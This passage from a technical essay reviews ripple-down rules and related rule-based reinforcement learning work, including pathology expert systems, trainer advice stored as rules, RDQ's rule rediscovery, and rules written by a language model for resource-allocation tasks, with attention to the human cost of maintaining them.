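Ripple-down rules are a method for keeping corrections small. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (Kang, Preston and Compton, 1998) traces the method to years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. Its maintainers noticed that experts justified their judgements but never explained how they had reached them, and that the justifications varied with the context.

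*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates the method with animals. An expert sees a frog and writes "if it croaks, it is a frog". After seeing a leopard, the expert adds "if it has black spots, it is a leopard", which the program tests only when the animal does not croak. The program then wrongly classifies a toad that croaks and has black spots as a frog. The expert leaves the first rule unchanged and attaches an exception to it, such as "if its back legs are short, it is a toad".

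The program stores each rule with the case that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. The expert has to pick a feature that distinguishes the toad from the original frog, so the frog still gets the right answer. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes rules, and each exception affects only cases that the failed rule would have decided.

Pathology laboratories have used such systems to add comments to test reports. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2005) describe one laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while its systems interpreted 6 million cases, or roughly one new rule per 380 cases. The software logged 353 hours of work on the rules, which is 77 seconds per rule and about 12 hours a month. Richards also reports that each rule takes about a minute of an expert's time, even in systems with thousands of rules, whereas in conventional systems each addition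 takes longer as the rule set grows.

The measured upkeep is very low, but the figures come from the method's own developers and leave out some of the work. Richards notes that an engineer will probably have to help at the start by defining the features, preparing the data and training the expert. The number of corrections also reflects only the errors that a pathologist noticed.

The method also has drawbacks for readers and editors. Because old rules stay in place, a reader has to follow the whole path to see what an exception means. In versions that can give several conclusions, the expert may have to correct the same mistake in more than one place, although commercial versions can make the repeated corrections automatically. Richards also describes a variant in which rules can use concepts that other rules define. This lets people reuse their work, but changing one concept can alter others,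 which seems to have made maintenance harder.

A designer could build a rule-based state in the same way. A fourth rule in a pattern table adds 24 values, but an exception to a single row would add only one state and three values, which could start as copies of that row's values. The other rows would keep their meaning. The difficulty is knowing when a correction is needed. A pathologist who reads a wrong comment usually knows the right one, but a trader who sees the agent lose money one evening can't tell whether the rule is too broad or the agent was unlucky.

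### Rules as lasting advice

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) used ripple-down rules to store a trainer's advice for a learning agent. Earlier agents typically used advice once and discarded it, so the trainer had to keep repeating it. This agent kept the advice and reused it whenever the rule's condition was true. The rules suggested actions but did not define the state. In Mountain Car, for example, the agent learned values for 400 small ranges of position and speed.

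The agent followed stored advice 80 per cent of the time at first, and less often with each episode. In a test with advice about single situations, the simulated trainer was right about 95 per cent of the time, a rate taken from an earlier trial with people. An agent that always followed the stored advice did well for a few episodes, but as wrong advice accumulated, it could no longer gain enough speed to leave the valley. The agent that gradually relied less on the advice did better than one without help.

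The main experiment compared advice about single situations with advice given as rules. Both kinds of trainer had the same knowledge, and the table shows how often each had to step in.

| Task and what the trainer knew | Advice on single situations | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, everywhere | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain Car, left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
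| Mountain Car, bottom of the valley | 45 | 3 |
| Driving, avoiding obstacles | 232 | 2 |

Performance was about the same with both kinds of advice. In the driving task, where a simulated car had to go fast without hitting anything, both agents did better than one without advice. In Mountain Car, where the advice covered only the bottom of the valley, both did worse than one without advice, probably because they followed it for too long.

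The trainers were computer programs that already contained the right rules, so the experiment doesn't show how long a person would take to write them. Bignold and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a rule to take more time and thought than a single recommendation. But in the first row of the table, rules would be slower overall only if writing one took more than 127 times as long as giving one recommendation. Both tasks suit rules unusually well, though. Two rules are enough for Mountain Car, and few real tasks are that simple.

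### When the world changes

Rules can also become outdated without anyone editing them. *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2023) describes RDQ, an agent that replaces its rules when its results get worse. RDQ is a DQN with added rules about which actions to avoid, such as "if a car is close by to the north, do not go up". It records actions that led to immediate death, ignores combinations it has seen fewer than ten times, and uses a logic program to find rules that explain the rest. If the network picks a forbidden action, the agent takes a random permitted one instead. It also trains the network to give forbidden actions a low probability.

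When an episode's reward drops below a threshold set by the designer, RDQ treats this as a sign that the world has changed. It deletes its record of fatal actions, because old and new evidence might conflict, and starts learning rules again.

Nikonova and colleagues trained the agents on one version of a game and then changed the game. In Crossroad, where the player crosses seven lanes of traffic, they used nine settings with 100 levels each. Eight changed the speeds or directions of the cars, and the ninth was the original with random noise. RDQ's score dropped slightly and soon recovered, whereas DQN and PPO lost much more in most settings and had not recovered after 1,000 episodes. RDQ also did better in FrozenLake, where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice. On new levels of Super Mario Bros, RDQ's score fell sharply too, but it learned the new levels faster than DQN and PPO.

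Crossroad is a favourable test because its rules hardly go out of date. Walking into a nearby car is fatal however fast the traffic moves, so most of what the agent had learned still applied. The results are good evidence that rules about lasting dangers help an agent adapt, but weaker evidence that it can repair rules that have become wrong. RDQ discards its rules and starts again, which Nikonova and colleagues call a limitation. They would prefer to update only the rules that no longer hold.

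Watching for a drop in reward also won't catch every outdated rule. Suppose a rule forbids an action that used to be fatal but is now the best one available. The agent avoids that action as long as any other is permitted, so it gets no evidence that the rule is wrong, and its reward may not fall. Rules that define states don't have this problem, because the agent can still try every action. But they can fail if the world changes so that two situations in the same row need different actions.

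Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, studied a different warning sign. Their program warns when a measurement is outside the range of earlier cases that satisfied the same sequence of rules. If the trading agent had only ever seen prices up to 10 per cent below their monthly average, a fall of 40 per cent would trigger a warning, even though "the price is below its monthly average" is true in both cases. This works before the agent has lost any money, but it can't detect a change in what familiar prices predict.

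### Rules from a language model

A language model can write rules far faster than a pathologist. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested rules written by a language model on three simulated tasks that involved allocating scarce resources. In two of them, the agent had five devices for monitoring the vital signs of new mothers. When a new patient arrived and no device was free, the agent had to take one from someone else. One of these simulators used data from a hospital in Uganda, and the other used data from a hospital in Boston. In the third task, the agent had a limited number of heat warnings and decided which days to issue them.

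At every step, a language model (usually GPT-4o mini) reads a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules, such as issuing a warning when the heat index is above 105°F, provided at least three warnings remain. A small neural network picks one of the five, and the language model then chooses an action that follows that rule and writes a short explanation. The network learns from the task reward plus a score for the rule, which the language model gives by answering three yes-or-no questions, including whether the rule alone is enough to identify the best action.

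After 2,000 steps, the method had a higher reward than PPO on all three tasks. When PPO was trained for 100,000 steps, it did better than the method on both device tasks but still not on heat warnings. The results are averages over only three runs. The method's advantage with little training is unsurprising, because PPO learns from numbers alone, while a language model starts with some information about heat and heart rates.

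Tec and colleagues also asked people to compare the explanations with those of a language model that reasoned without this method. Most participants preferred the new method's explanations, based on 21 valid responses for heat warnings and 20 for the Ugandan task. A larger language model agreed in all but one case. However, the two agents sometimes chose different actions. In one published example, a device is free and the instructions are to use a free device whenever there is one. One agent gives out that device, while the other takes one from a patient. Participants may have preferred the explanation for using the free device because the decision was better, so the survey doesn't measure the quality of the explanations separately from the quality of the actions.

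The survey also asked which explanations contained hallucinations (invented content). For the Ugandan task, 42.4 per cent of the human answers and 81.7 per cent of the language model's named only the comparison method. The new method did much better. In the questionnaire, "none" means that neither explanation contained hallucinations, but Tec and colleagues treat it as referring to missing explanations and report that hallucinations were most common there.

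These rules justify individual actions and do not form a fixed state. The model writes new ones at every step, so there is no lasting list for a person to maintain and no table of values for each rule. This avoids some of the upkeep described above, such as deciding what to do with old values after an edit. But approving the current rules gives little assurance that later ones will be acceptable, especially if someone replaces the language model.

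The language model writes five rules at each of 2,000 steps, or 10,000 rules per training run, for at most $10 in fees. (An appendix mentions 2 million steps per run, which is probably a mistake.) A pathologist who took 77 seconds per rule would need about 214 hours to write that many. But a person who spent one minute checking each of the 2,000 rules that the network picked would still need 33 hours.

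Some checking is necessary. One published rule for heat warnings is to issue a warning if the heat index is above last week's average. Another is not to issue one on a weekday with an index above 95°F unless the weekend forecast is above 100°F. These rules contradict each other on a Tuesday at 97°F after a cooler week and before a mild weekend. The automated scoring can't replace a person, since one of its three questions got the answer "yes" at every step. Tec and colleagues call for experts to validate the rules and for continued monitoring of what the language model writes. Newer models would probably write better rules, but someone would still have to check that they do.

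For a rule-based state, it would make more sense to have a language model propose candidate rules once, as Raman and colleagues' method allows, and then keep a short list of them. People could check each rule before training, and their work would remain useful until the list changed.

### Counting the cost

Only the pathology figures measure upkeep in hours of human work. The XCON reports count changed rules, Bignold and colleagues count how often a program gave advice, and Tec and colleagues give the price of generating rules but not of checking them. Other statements about upkeep are plausible but untested. Nikonova and colleagues point out that RDQ keeps its rules in a text file that a person can edit while the agent is running, but they did not have anyone try it. Bougie's claim that rules from existing data require no extra human effort leaves out the work of choosing the data and labels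 and checking the resulting rules. Glanois and colleagues warn that hand-designed symbols adapt poorly, but they don't support this with measurements of editing time either.

After an edit, a learning agent needs more experience. This may be the largest burden of upkeep for such an agent, but even the pathology figures don't include it. The trading agent has 24 values and 250 evenings a year, or about ten evenings per value if it tries everything equally often. If the daily results vary with a standard deviation of €1, each value is typically off by about €0.30 after a year. Moving one threshold changes what all eight rows mean. If the trader moves one every year and has no stored observations to train on, the agent never gets more than about ten evenings per value under the same set of rules, even though each edit takes only a minute.
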